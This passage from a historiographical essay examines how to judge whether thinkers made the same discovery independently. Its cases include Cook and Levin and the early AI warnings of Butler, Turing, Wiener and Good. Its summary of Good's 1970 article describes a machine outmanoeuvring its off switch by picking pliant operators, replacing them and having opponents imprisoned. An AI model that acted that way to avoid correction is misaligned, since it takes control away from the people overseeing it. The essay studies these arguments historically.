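Patent lawyers have since had much the same argument. In "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that two or more teams independently invent almost every significant technology at about the same time, and he proposed changes to patent law on that basis. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objected that Lemley had tacitly assumed the teams had the same invention. Critics writing for IPWatchdog (2011) had already complained that two historical articles he relied on do not identify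 any invention that somebody claimed. A patent spells out its owner's invention feature by feature, so patent lawyers are used to a strict standard for deciding whether two inventions are the same.

The standard can also be too strict. Newton and Leibniz used different notation and justified their methods differently, and a historian who counted every such difference would have to leave the calculus off a list of multiple discoveries. The right standard depends on the purpose of the comparison. A patent court needs to decide who owns a device, while someone asking whether two people's agreement supports a conclusion needs to know whether both reached that conclusion and what each based it on.

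Two 1966 works, by Jones and Cade, are a good example of a loose match, though Muehlhauser treated them as making the same argument. In Jones's *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Cade thought governments would hand over their decisions without a machine seizing power, because a machine gives poor advice if its owners withhold information from it. He also thought countries that agreed would come to dominate those that refused. Both men expected rivalry between states to end in rule by machines, but better control over computers would remove the danger in Jones's story, while the danger Cade described would remain even if every computer obeyed its orders.

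### What the discoverers of energy conservation found

The best-known supposed multiple discovery in which the thinkers turn out to have had different ideas is the conservation of energy, the law that energy changes form while the total stays the same. Ogburn and Thomas wrote that James Joule, William Thomson, Ludwig Colding and Hermann Helmholtz each formulated it independently in 1847, and that Robert Mayer had anticipated them in 1842.

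The historian of science Thomas Kuhn examined the case more closely in "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery" (1959). He counted twelve pioneers, but they had found different things. Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz stated a general principle of conservation. Four others, including the engineer Sadi Carnot, had worked out that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, which is only one part of the later theory. The other four, including Michael Faraday and the chemist Justus Liebig, had described electricity, heat and motion as forms of a single indestructible power. Kuhn concluded that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" (quoted in Whitty, 2017, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). Instead, the parts of the theory appeared in those years, quickly and in no particular order, and physicists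 soon put them together.

The number of discoverers therefore depends on what counts as the discovery. Ogburn and Thomas counted four, or five with Mayer, and Kuhn counted twelve. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, raises the number to twenty. Galton did not try to count them, and wrote in *English Men of Science* (1874) that the idea of conservation has "unnumbered roots".

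The new study also casts doubt on how independently the pioneers worked. Almost all of the twenty had some contact with others in the group or knew of their work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had thought. Both Mayer and Helmholtz started thinking about how living bodies produce heat and do work after reading Liebig's muddled argument about "vital force". If the study is right, the standard example of simultaneous discovery fails because the pioneers found different things and did not work independently.

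The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) raise the more basic question of whether people can discover a theoretical generalisation, such as the conservation of energy, in the way that they discover a place. Two theorists may word a principle differently and attach it to different pictures of the world, which makes their findings harder to compare than two explorers' coordinates. Some of the supposed discoverers of energy conservation doubted that energy existed in nature at all.

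The control concern is also a generalisation, and its four claims are a later summary. Anyone who reads Butler or Turing with that summary in mind will be tempted to credit them with claims they left out.

### Degrees of resemblance

Merton knew that resemblance comes in degrees. In 1963 Merton still wrote of "similar discoveries" without saying how similar they had to be. A few years later, in the essay "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory", he set out a scale:

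- A *rediscovery* has the same substance as the earlier finding, or could at least take its place.
- An *anticipation* overlaps with the later idea, but its author does not concentrate on the same implications or draw them out.
- An *adumbration* only vaguely resembles the later idea, and its author follows up practically none of the consequences.

Merton used the word *adumbrationism* for the habit of searching old books for foreshadowings of later ideas to show that nothing is new. People who search this way nearly always find something. Merton quoted the philosopher A. N. Whitehead on this point: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Galton wrote that vague and imperfect ideas float about in conversation and literature until somebody sees them clearly.

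The case of the mathematician John von Neumann illustrates the scale. In lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes, he said that automata above a critical level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Ten years later Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The two ideas share a structure and a metaphor. But von Neumann was explaining how automata can reproduce without degenerating, and he drew no conclusion in the passage about what would happen to people. He therefore anticipated Good's mechanism but at most adumbrated the control concern.

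Merton gave no rule for distinguishing an anticipation from an adumbration, and two careful readers could classify von Neumann differently. Merton's scale is still useful because it directs attention to what an author concluded from a remark rather than how the remark was worded.

### The central message

The economist Don Patinkin developed a stricter test to settle a dispute over who first reached the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). Many economists believed that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Sweden known as the Stockholm School had reached it before Keynes. Patinkin (1989) treated Kalecki's case as a test of Merton's claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples. He asked whether the theory was Kalecki's *central message*, meaning the main claim his work set out to make. On this view, an author who mentions an idea in passing has not discovered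 it, because he has not recognised its importance.

To apply the test, we first have to identify Keynes's central message. Patinkin (1979), in *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the “Stockholm School”*, took it to be the role of output in bringing the economy into balance. Suppose people save a quarter of their income and firms invest 100. Saving equals investment when income is 400. If firms cut investment to 75, people at first try to save more than firms want to invest. Sales drop, and income falls until it reaches 300, where saving is also 75. The fall in output has restored the balance, but it may leave many people without work.

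Patinkin searched the pre-1934 writings of Knut Wicksell, Erik Lindahl, Gunnar Myrdal and Bertil Ohlin for this claim and did not find it. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?* he argued that the Swedes and Kalecki had mostly worked on different problems from Keynes, and that when they did address a similar problem, what they said about it was not part of their central messages. Kalecki, as Patinkin read him, was mainly explaining why investment rises and falls in cycles. Amadeo (1986), in *The Post-Wicksellian approach to The Theory of Employment and Price Determination*, also distinguishes Keynes from the Swedes by his subject, endemic unemployment.

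Kalecki saw it differently. An economist who knew him recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had taken a year's leave to write his own version of the theory when somebody in Stockholm gave him Keynes's book. He read on, hoping it would turn into something else, but it was the book he had intended to write, and he spent three days in bed. This story is compatible with Patinkin's verdict, because Patinkin's test measures what a person published, which can lag behind what he thinks. Kalecki may have had the whole theory in his head by 1936 even though his published articles had a different main point.

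*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* criticizes Patinkin's method itself. Several German economists had worked out and applied Keynesian theories before 1936, then rejected parts of the *General Theory* when it appeared. Their central message differed from Keynes's, so Patinkin's method could not deal with work that both anticipated Keynes and went beyond him. The paper accepts this difference but disputes whether it should decide if they had the same idea. This is a fair objection, since people can share most of a theory while disagreeing about what is most important in it.

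Another weakness is that readers disagree about a book's central message. Economists who define Keynes's message more broadly or more narrowly than Patinkin did will get different lists of forerunners.

The test is useful for AI because it is tempting to lift one alarming sentence out of a long paper about something else. But the test was designed to decide who deserves credit. A reader who wants to know what Turing believed can learn something from a passing remark, though it is weaker evidence than a sustained argument, mainly because he may have given it little thought.

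### How specific the match is

Some matches are impressive because the shared idea is so detailed. Whitty describes the case of the Bernoulli numbers, which appeared in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in a posthumous work by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Both men were looking for formulas for sums of powers. The first few are

1 + 2 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6

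1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = n⁴/4 + n³/2 + n²/4

1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴ = n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30

The number multiplying plain n at the end of each formula is a Bernoulli number. It is 1/2 in the first formula, 1/6 in the second, 0 in the third, where the term is missing, and −1/30 in the fourth. The sequence continues 0, 1/42, 0, −1/30, 0, 5/66. Anyone who has these numbers can also calculate the other coefficients, and so write down the formula for any power. Whitty quotes two historians of the case who call the numbers "a far more specific discovery" than determinants and say that no general trend in the science made them inevitable.

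The Bernoulli numbers were already essentially present in a formula that Johann Faulhaber published in 1631, but Seki and Bernoulli were the first to make them explicit. On Merton's scale, Faulhaber anticipated Seki and Bernoulli, who both made the same discovery.

A case from economics shows that the number of people who count as discovering a theory can depend on how specifically it is described. Niehans (1992), in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, points out that people have always known that a second helping gives less satisfaction than the first. He calls this everyday wisdom, which anyone of average intelligence can rediscover daily, and he sees no sense in looking for forerunners of it. Hermann Gossen's real achievement, in 1854, was a rule for dividing one's income: people get the most satisfaction when the last mark they spend on each good brings them the same amount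 of it. Hardly anybody read Gossen's book. William Stanley Jevons found the rule again in 1871, and Léon Walras did so in 1874 with a mathematician's help. Historians usually count Carl Menger as a third discoverer of the same theory, but Niehans says that Menger did not get as far as the rule. Menger therefore counts alongside Jevons and Walras only if the theory is described loosely, while Gossen counts as their forerunner under either description.

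Versions of the control concern appear in very old stories about wishes that come true in a terrible way and servants who overthrow their masters. If two authors say only that clever machines might turn on us, they may share nothing more than those stories. The match is more significant if both give the same reason why, say, an off switch would not help.

A very exact match can also suggest copying. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good had opened his 1965 article with almost exactly the same sentence, apart from the word "may", so nobody would count Lukasiewicz's version as a second discovery. The match between Seki and Bernoulli does not raise this suspicion because Japan had so little contact with Europe.

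Whitty adds a distinction between rediscovering a theorem and rediscovering its proof. Two people can reach the same conclusion by different arguments, and this is common among the AI warnings.

### What the four authors wrote

#### Butler

In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler describes machines as a new form of life that develops as animals and plants do, only much faster, with people doing the breeding. In time, he says, people will find themselves "the inferior race". His claim that machines will surpass people rests on an analogy with evolution.

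He also argues that correction may fail because people depend on machines, not because the machines are cunning. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, people already depend on machines so completely that their servitude has begun. He foresees people losing their supremacy, not going extinct. He expects machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, probably in some comfort. He does not describe goal mismatch, since nobody in the letter gives a machine an instruction that goes wrong.

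The takeover is plainly the letter's central message, but it is harder to say how seriously Butler meant it. Two years later he published another piece, which describes machines as extra limbs of the human body that make their owners more powerful.

#### Turing

Turing gave two talks on the subject in 1951. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture in Manchester, he mostly explained how one might educate a machine to learn from experience. Near the end he supposed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

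In the lecture, therefore, Turing gave a short argument that machines would surpass people, but hardly any argument that they would take control. He did not say why the machines would want control or why people could not stop them from taking it. He also did not say what to do about it.

In the other talk, a BBC radio broadcast called "Can Digital Computers Think?", he was more cautious. He said that if a machine can think, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He allowed that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said people would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, and judged the danger from machines to be closer. So he raised the question of whether people could correct the machines without claiming that they would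 fail, and much of the harm he described was to human pride. In both talks his main subject was whether machines can think, and the danger was an afterthought.

#### Wiener

Norbert Wiener argued at length that goal mismatch was a concern, both in his well-known paper and long before it. In an unpublished 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, he retold old stories about genies and wishes and wrote that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that the editor turned down two drafts.

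"Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) adds an argument about time. Wiener said that learning machines could already exceed some of their designers' limitations, for instance at board games. They also work so fast that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism comes too late. The people in charge must therefore be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Wiener's gravest example is a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. It might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

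Wiener thus makes and connects the claims about goal mismatch, failed correction and catastrophe. His claim about machines surpassing humans is weaker than Turing's, because his argument only requires a machine to be fast and effective at a particular task. But he also said that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that the dominance Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines improved.

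Newspapers presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Freethink, and the comparison is a good example of a loose match. Butler's machines replace people by outgrowing them, while Wiener's can ruin their owners by obeying them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, may also have confused the two concerns. He replied to Wiener that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and gives out only what people have put in. This is a fair answer to Butler, but it does little against Wiener's main argument, because Wiener was worried about machines that carry out exactly what people have put in.

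#### Good

I. J. Good's contribution changed from one text to the next. In a few sentences of "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" (1959), a report on other matters, he predicted that once people had built a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good therefore claimed that machines would surpass people, proposed a new mechanism for this, and recognized catastrophe as a possible result. He saw that the machines' goals would matter, but he did not explain how people might get them wrong.

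"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) is more famous, and people who warn about AI often quote it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso is the only part of the argument that bears on correction. Good began the article by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and most of the article is about how to build one. By Patinkin's test, it was an argument for ultraintelligent machines that included a caution about them.

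Good took the caution much further in "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970), which Muehlhauser quotes at length. To those who suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed, and later imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch the motivation of politicians, and he called for an association to consider the subject. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

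This is the fullest argument for failed correction in any of the seven texts. Good was oddly relaxed about catastrophe. He thought that if unconscious machines replaced humanity, the world would be pointless and so have a value of zero, which is better than the value of societies where most people live in misery. The article covers the social effects of computers in general, and the warning is a substantial part of it.

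### Which of them agree

The table sets out the four claims as each text makes them.

| Text | Surpassing | Goal mismatch | Failed correction | Catastrophe | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler 1863 | Yes: machines evolve faster than people | No | Yes: people depend on machines | Loss of supremacy | Central message |
| Turing 1951, lecture | Yes: machines learn and do not die | No | Not argued | Machines take control | Closing remark |
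| Turing 1951, radio | Yes, if machines can think | No | Left open: switching off might work | Humiliation, perhaps replacement | Passing remark |
| Wiener 1960 | In part: at particular tasks | Yes: machines pursue the stated purpose | Yes: machines act too fast | Ruin, even of a nation | Central message |
| Good 1959 | Yes: machines design better ones | Hinted at: they need the right aim | No | Extermination possible | Passing remark |
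| Good 1965 | Yes: intelligence explosion | No | A proviso only | Not argued | Surpassing central, control in passing |
| Good 1970 | Yes | In part: watch their motivation | Yes: machines outmanoeuvre people | Redundancy and extinction | Substantial part |

Whether Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good had the same idea depends on how narrowly we define it. If the idea is only that machines may surpass people and end up in charge, all four had it, which makes six pairs. If each must also give a reason why people could not stop the machines, Turing no longer qualifies, and three pairs remain. If the danger must also come partly from the goals the machines are given, only Wiener and Good qualify, and Good only because of his 1970 article. If all of this must be the author's central message, only Wiener qualifies, and there is no multiple discovery to explain.

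The question of independence therefore matters most for Wiener and Good. Both thought that people might be unable to correct a machine once it was running, and both concluded that its purpose had to be right from the start. In Whitty's terms, they share a theorem but not a proof, because they argued for the premise differently. Wiener feared that people would be too slow, and Good feared that the machine would outwit them.

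Turing and Good agree on less, but still enough to ask whether they reached it separately. Both expected machines to overtake people quickly once they reached a certain level, and both thought people might then lose control. Good's explosion is a more specific mechanism than anything in Turing's talks. Butler and Turing share little except the prediction that machines would take over, and Turing referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he made it. The other three pairs, Butler with Wiener, Butler with Good, and Turing with Wiener, share only the general fear that machines might dominate people. That fear is close to everyday wisdom, and two people could easily share it without either having read the other or thought hard about machines.

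## How can one tell whether two thinkers were independent?

Wiener and Good both concluded that people must get a machine's purpose right before they switch it on. A reader cannot tell from their texts alone whether Good took that conclusion from Wiener, because a borrowed idea can read exactly like a rediscovered one. Most of the evidence comes from what each person had read, whom they knew and when they first wrote the idea down.

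Independence is also a matter of degree, and four grades cover most cases:

- *Derived*: one thinker took the idea from the other, as Lukasiewicz evidently took his sentence about ultraintelligent machines from Good.
- *Prompted*: news of somebody else's idea set a thinker off, but he did the reasoning afresh. In 1609 Galileo heard that someone in the Netherlands had made a spyglass, and he worked out for himself how to build one.
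- *Common-source*: both thinkers drew on a third person's work. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances in 2013 on the gaps between prime numbers, and Whitty traces both to a breakthrough that three other mathematicians had made in 2005.
- *Separate*: nobody knows of any link, as with Seki and Bernoulli.

The last grade is always provisional because it describes the state of the evidence. Finding no contact in the archives does not prove that two people were never in touch, since a single letter showing otherwise could still turn up.

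### A trial case: Cook and Levin

The discovery of NP-completeness is a good practice case because the two discoverers lived on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain and several people involved have described what happened.

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Suppose a logical formula has fifty variables, each either true or false. Checking whether a given set of values makes the formula true is quick, but finding such a set by trial and error may take 2⁵⁰ attempts, about a million billion. Computer scientists call problems with quickly checkable answers NP problems. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. An NP problem is *NP-complete* if every other NP problem translates into it, so that a fast method for solving it would solve them all.

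In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook, who was at the University of Toronto, proved essentially this for logical formulas and for the problem of finding one network inside another. Leonid Levin, a young mathematician in Moscow, announced the same kind of result for six problems in 1973, and two of the six match Cook's. Mathematicians agree that the two men found roughly the same thing, so the only remaining question is whether they found it independently.

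There are eight tests to apply.

| Test | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Could the later thinker have seen the earlier text? | Submission dates, lecture lists, library records, translations |
| Citations | Does either cite the other, or do both cite the same works? | References, acknowledgements, citation indexes |
| Personal contact | Did they, or people close to them, meet or write? | Letters, diaries, memoirs |
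| Shared venues | Did they attend the same conferences, departments or mailing lists? | Attendance lists, list archives, staff records |
| Funding | Did the money come before the belief or after it? | Grant records, set against the first dated statement |
| Common sources | Had both read or watched the same things? | Textbooks, syllabuses, popular fiction of the period |
| Shared peculiarities | Do they share details that the subject did not force on them? | The two texts, side by side |
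| Records and testimony | What did each write privately at the time, and say later? | Notebooks, drafts, interviews |

### Dates and availability

Dates are a sensible place to start, because nobody can copy a text that does not exist yet. Publication dates can mislead, though, since publication often comes long after discovery. Judged by them alone, Levin had two years in which to copy Cook. Boris Trakhtenbrot, who had worked on the same questions in Novosibirsk, gives a fuller chronology in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984). He reports that Levin presented his results at two seminars in Moscow and one in Leningrad in 1971, then submitted the paper in June 1972. Cook's work, he says, reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973, and in March of that year the audience at a conference for Kolmogorov's seventieth birthday still knew nothing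 about it.

If Trakhtenbrot is right, Levin had his results at least a year before he could have read Cook's. However, Trakhtenbrot could only know when he and his colleagues heard of Cook. Levin could have learned of Cook's results earlier from a single copy of the paper in a Moscow library or from a traveller's notes. He would not have needed a translation. In the memoir *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, V'yugin (2019), a mathematician who worked with Levin, recalls that both of them could read a mathematical paper in English almost without a dictionary.

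Dates can also make independent work look borrowed, because people leave most of what is available to them unread. Levin's paper came out in an awkward and confusing English translation. In 1984 Trakhtenbrot was still complaining that people in the West did not know exactly what Levin had done, or when. An American who repeated one of Levin's results in those years might have had the paper in the library and never opened it.

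### Citations

Cook's paper has eight references, none of them Soviet, while Levin's has four, all Soviet, and he thanks only Soviet colleagues. So neither man cites the other, and the papers share no references. Looking for papers that share references is called "bibliographic coupling". Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, says that he often used it to find research that scientists had unwittingly duplicated, and that exposing such duplication was one purpose of the Science Citation Index, which he created.

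Cook and Levin both relied on Turing's imaginary machine, but this measure shows no connection between them because neither cited Turing. By 1971 every specialist knew whose machine it was, so a reference would have seemed pedantic.

An idea can become so familiar that people stop citing the person who had it, and eventually most of them no longer know who that was. Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*, and it happened to him. Garfield found just over 240 papers that cite Merton's 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action, while a database search found at least 60,000 that use the term. The gap overstates the neglect, because anyone might put those ordinary words together and some authors cite Merton's later books instead. But even if nine in ten of those papers owed Merton nothing, the other 6,000 would far outnumber the ones that cite the article.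 The lack of a reference to Wiener or Good is therefore very weak evidence that a recent author didn't get the idea from them.

Some authors leave a name out on purpose. Whitty thinks it quite conceivable that Augustin-Louis Cauchy knew that Évariste Galois had found what is still called Cauchy's theorem slightly before him. Whitty also mentions a suggestion that Cauchy disregarded Galois's ideas on political or religious grounds.

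A citation can also suggest influence where there was none. Someone who works out an idea alone and then finds a predecessor will usually cite the predecessor. Later readers see only the citation and may assume that the idea came from the earlier work.

#### Forgotten sources

An honest author may also leave out a source because he has forgotten it. Psychologists use the word *cryptomnesia* for a memory that comes back without its origin, so that the person mistakes it for a new thought. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested for it in *Cryptomnesia* (1989). People in small groups took turns naming members of a category, then tried to recall their own items and to think of ones that nobody had mentioned. The participants were told not to repeat other people's items, but they still repeated them about 3 to 9 percent of the time.

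The experiment has the same difficulty as the historical cases. A participant who offers as "new" an item that a neighbour gave earlier may have remembered it without knowing, or may have thought of it again independently, because common words come to mind easily. The percentages also apply to lists of words over a short period, so they can't be assumed to hold for arguments that people met twenty years ago.

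A later experiment is closer to how people absorb arguments. In *When Elaboration Leads to Appropriation* (2005), Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead asked people to think of ways to improve ideas that others had produced. Doing so made them more likely to claim those ideas as their own later, but picturing the ideas did not. This is worrying for anyone who relies on testimony. A thinker who hears a warning, doubts it, and spends months repairing its weak points has done a lot of real reasoning, and may sincerely remember the whole argument as his own. He would then describe his concern as separate when it should be graded as prompted.

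### Contact and shared venues

There is no known evidence that Cook and Levin were in contact before 1973. Cook presented his paper in 1971 at the third meeting of a new American conference. Levin says in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the conference's proceedings were then unknown and inaccessible in the Soviet Union. V'yugin, writing about 1975 to 1978, describes how isolated Levin was. Levin did not ask to attend conferences in the West because the authorities would never have let him go. V'yugin's own employers told him that he would need eighteen different permissions even for a conference in Czechoslovakia. Sending a paper abroad required an official certificate that it contained no discovery. Because V'yugin describes later years, his account is only indirect evidence about 1971.

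The same memoir also shows how an idea might have crossed the Soviet border. Foreigners often visited Levin's Moscow flat, among them an American who had been to the Soviet Union several times, and the mathematician Peter Gács came repeatedly from Hungary to work with him. Those visits seem to have come after the discovery. But they show why it is useful to ask about go-betweens as well as direct meetings, because a single visitor can carry an idea into or out of a country even when journals are blocked.

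Contact between two thinkers does not show that one influenced the other, or in which direction. Cook and Richard Karp both worked at Berkeley in the late 1960s, and Karp soon afterwards proved that about twenty more problems were NP-complete. In 1998 a member of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics asked whether their discoveries had been independent. Cook replied that Karp had based his work on Cook's paper (Cook 1998, *Re: Cook vs Karp on NP completeness*). Karp's results therefore count as derived, but the link was the paper, which Cook wrote after leaving Berkeley.

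Shared venues are weaker evidence of influence than personal contact. Many people at a conference miss most of the talks, and subscribers to a mailing list delete much of it unread. Even at the standards meetings that Kang and Bekkers studied, most people who sat in the same room did not come away with the same invention. But absence from an attendance list doesn't establish independence either, because a person may have heard the ideas second-hand from someone who was there.

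### Funding

Money can give people a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the truth, so it matters whether they were funded before or after they formed the belief. If someone receives a grant to study a danger and later becomes convinced of it, the grant may have helped convince them, or at least introduced them to people who did. If they had said the same thing in print ten years before anyone paid them, the money cannot explain why they came to believe it, though it may still explain why they kept saying it and why so many people have heard of them.

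Someone who held a view before receiving a grant may still have been influenced by money, because people sometimes adopt a view in the hope of being funded. A funder may also look for people who already hold the view. Each of them is then sincere and reached it without being paid, but the group gives a false impression of how common the view is. And a grant that came before the view may be harmless, just as a university does not buy a physicist's opinion about machines by paying the physicist's salary for twenty years.

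Cook and Levin pass this test easily. *An Interview with Stephen Cook* (Frana, 2002) mentions several grants that Cook received from the National Research Council between 1970 and 1980 to work on this problem and others. Most of that money came after the discovery, and none of it came from anyone who also paid Levin. Levin had little reason to expect any reward. According to V'yugin, the KGB and the Communist Party committee had kept him out of graduate school despite Kolmogorov's support, and Kolmogorov then helped him find temporary posts.

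Readers have more reason to ask who paid for a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet than who paid for a theorem. Any competent reader can check a theorem's proof and ignore the author's motives, but no one can check the prediction that way.

### Common sources

Cook and Levin shared more background than their reference lists suggest. Cook told Frana that the work around him at the time included Michael Rabin's articles on the difficulty of computation. Trakhtenbrot says Rabin's 1960 report became available in the Soviet Union in 1963. V'yugin remembers Levin telling him in the early 1970s about his own results on theorems by Rabin and Manuel Blum. Levin's results were published together with a Russian translation of a paper by Blum. American ideas therefore reached Soviet researchers openly and in print, although they arrived late.

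Claude Shannon's earlier work on electrical switching circuits inspired the Moscow seminars of the 1950s, where the Soviet interest in brute-force search began. Trakhtenbrot first learned of Shannon's work in a letter from Sergei Yablonsky, who organised one of the seminars. The American computer scientist Juris Hartmanis named Shannon as a strong influence on his approach to measuring computation.

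A more specific link may run through Hao Wang, who supervised Cook's doctorate. Wang had studied puzzles in which one must cover a surface with square tiles so that touching edges match. Cook's 1971 paper cites one of Wang's articles on these "dominoes" for a method of turning questions about machines into questions of logic. Levin says he began with a tiling problem. Each row of tiles can represent a machine's memory at one step, and the matching rules allow only legal steps, so completing the pattern means finding a successful computation. Cook's proof uses the same kind of grid, with variables for the symbol in each square of memory at each step. Neither man names Wang's tiles as a shared source, but they plausibly were one.

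Their shared sources only slightly weaken the case that Cook and Levin were independent, because any two people with a similar education will have some sources in common. A shared source matters more if it contained the conclusion than if it contained only materials for it. Rabin, Shannon and Wang did not say that a single search problem could stand in for all the others. Cook and Levin each had to take that step himself, and either could have failed to. Stories of rebellious machines, by contrast, already contain the conclusion that machines could be dangerous.

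Common sources also don't explain everything about a shared discovery. Cook told Frana that there had been "something in the air", but Whitty warns that calling the time "ripe" wastes an opportunity, because it hides how different the two routes were. Cook started from mathematical logic and wanted a way to compare programs that prove theorems. Levin started from Kolmogorov's theory of complexity and a Soviet dispute over whether Yablonsky had really proved, in 1959, that brute-force search is sometimes unavoidable.

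### Shared peculiarities

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and introduced mistakes. Scholars use those mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which. If two manuscripts agree where the text is correct, they may have inherited the correct text from the author's original by different routes. If both have the same absurd mistake in the same place, probably one was copied from the other or both were copied from a third manuscript that contained it.

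Publishers have used the same principle to catch copying. Rural Telephone, a small company in Kansas, put some invented subscribers in its directory. Four of them appeared in a directory from another publisher, Feist, which showed that Feist had copied listings from Rural.

An odd example, an unusual term or a misquotation shared by two writers can be evidence that they were not independent. A writer illustrating a machine that pursues a harmless goal too far could choose any product. If she chooses paperclips, she has almost certainly come across Bostrom's story, directly or through somebody else.

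Two people can make the same mistake without copying. When two lines of a manuscript end with the same word, a tired scribe's eye may jump from one to the other, and two scribes can easily do this independently. Similarly, Cook and Levin both tried and failed to show that graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, is NP-complete. Cook wrote that he had not been able to add it to his list. Levin says that he tried for a long time and decided it would take somebody cleverer. Their shared failure is not evidence of copying, because the obstacle was in the mathematics and anyone who tried the problem would have met it. A shared peculiarity is evidence of descent only if the subject did not force it on both authors.

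The rest of the comparison favours independence. Levin wrote of "universal" search problems, and Cook of problems that "reduce" to one another. In Cook's version, a machine solving one problem may put many questions to an imaginary oracle that answers another. Levin instead translated each problem directly into a single equivalent one, and translated the solutions as well. His paper also contains a theorem about the fastest possible search method, which Cook's lacks. The different wording is weaker evidence than these technical differences, because someone who has thought through a borrowed idea will naturally put it in his own terms, and someone who wants to hide the borrowing will do so deliberately.

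### Private records and testimony

The best evidence that a thinker reached an idea independently is a dated private record from before he could have met the other person's idea. A notebook entry or a letter is hard to embellish afterwards, and the writer usually had no priority dispute in mind. But such a record shows only that he had the idea by a certain date, not that he had it without help. A short note may also contain only a hint of the idea, which he later reads as the full idea because he knows what came next.

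For Levin, the evidence is the lectures he gave in 1971, which are in some ways better than a notebook because other people heard them. Trakhtenbrot attended a later lecture in Novosibirsk, in April 1972, and recalls that the audience recognised its importance at once. He says that he and his colleagues learned of the results only that month, so he probably got the dates of the earlier lectures from others.

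Levin's own account is detailed enough to check in places. He had been excited by Kolmogorov's work of 1965 and saw that it gave a fastest possible method for any search problem. He used tiling as an illustration and remarked that every other search problem could be turned into it. Kolmogorov thought the method too abstract to publish but liked the remark. Then Yuri Alberton, Levin's roommate, dismissed tiling as a toy problem, and Levin set out to show that more serious problems were just as hard. Kolmogorov finally agreed to support publishing the method if Levin included those results. The paper fits this account, since it contains both the method and the hardness results, and Levin thanks Alberton in it.

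A person who says "I thought of it myself" is usually claiming credit, so testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Levin admits that he had thought his most famous result was of narrow interest. Cook wrote in 1998 that Levin had reached similar ideas independently of him and Karp, which meant sharing the credit. But Cook did not know first-hand what Levin had read in Moscow, so he can reliably testify only that he did not get the idea from Levin.

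Vague recollections need particular care. V'yugin remembers that somebody else had once just solved a problem Levin was working on, and that Kolmogorov told Levin they were mature enough not to be disappointed. V'yugin does not name the problem, and nothing in the story connects it with NP-completeness, so the story does not show that Levin had heard of Cook's work.

People can also exaggerate how much earlier thinkers influenced them. A scientist who holds an unpopular view may attribute it to Turing because a famous predecessor makes it more respectable, even if he read Turing only after making up his mind.

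### How courts infer copying

Judges face a similar problem when one author accuses another of copying. Because people rarely witness copying, American courts let a plaintiff prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff with no evidence of access must show similarities so striking that they rule out coincidence. An author who created a work independently has not infringed, however closely it matches the earlier one.

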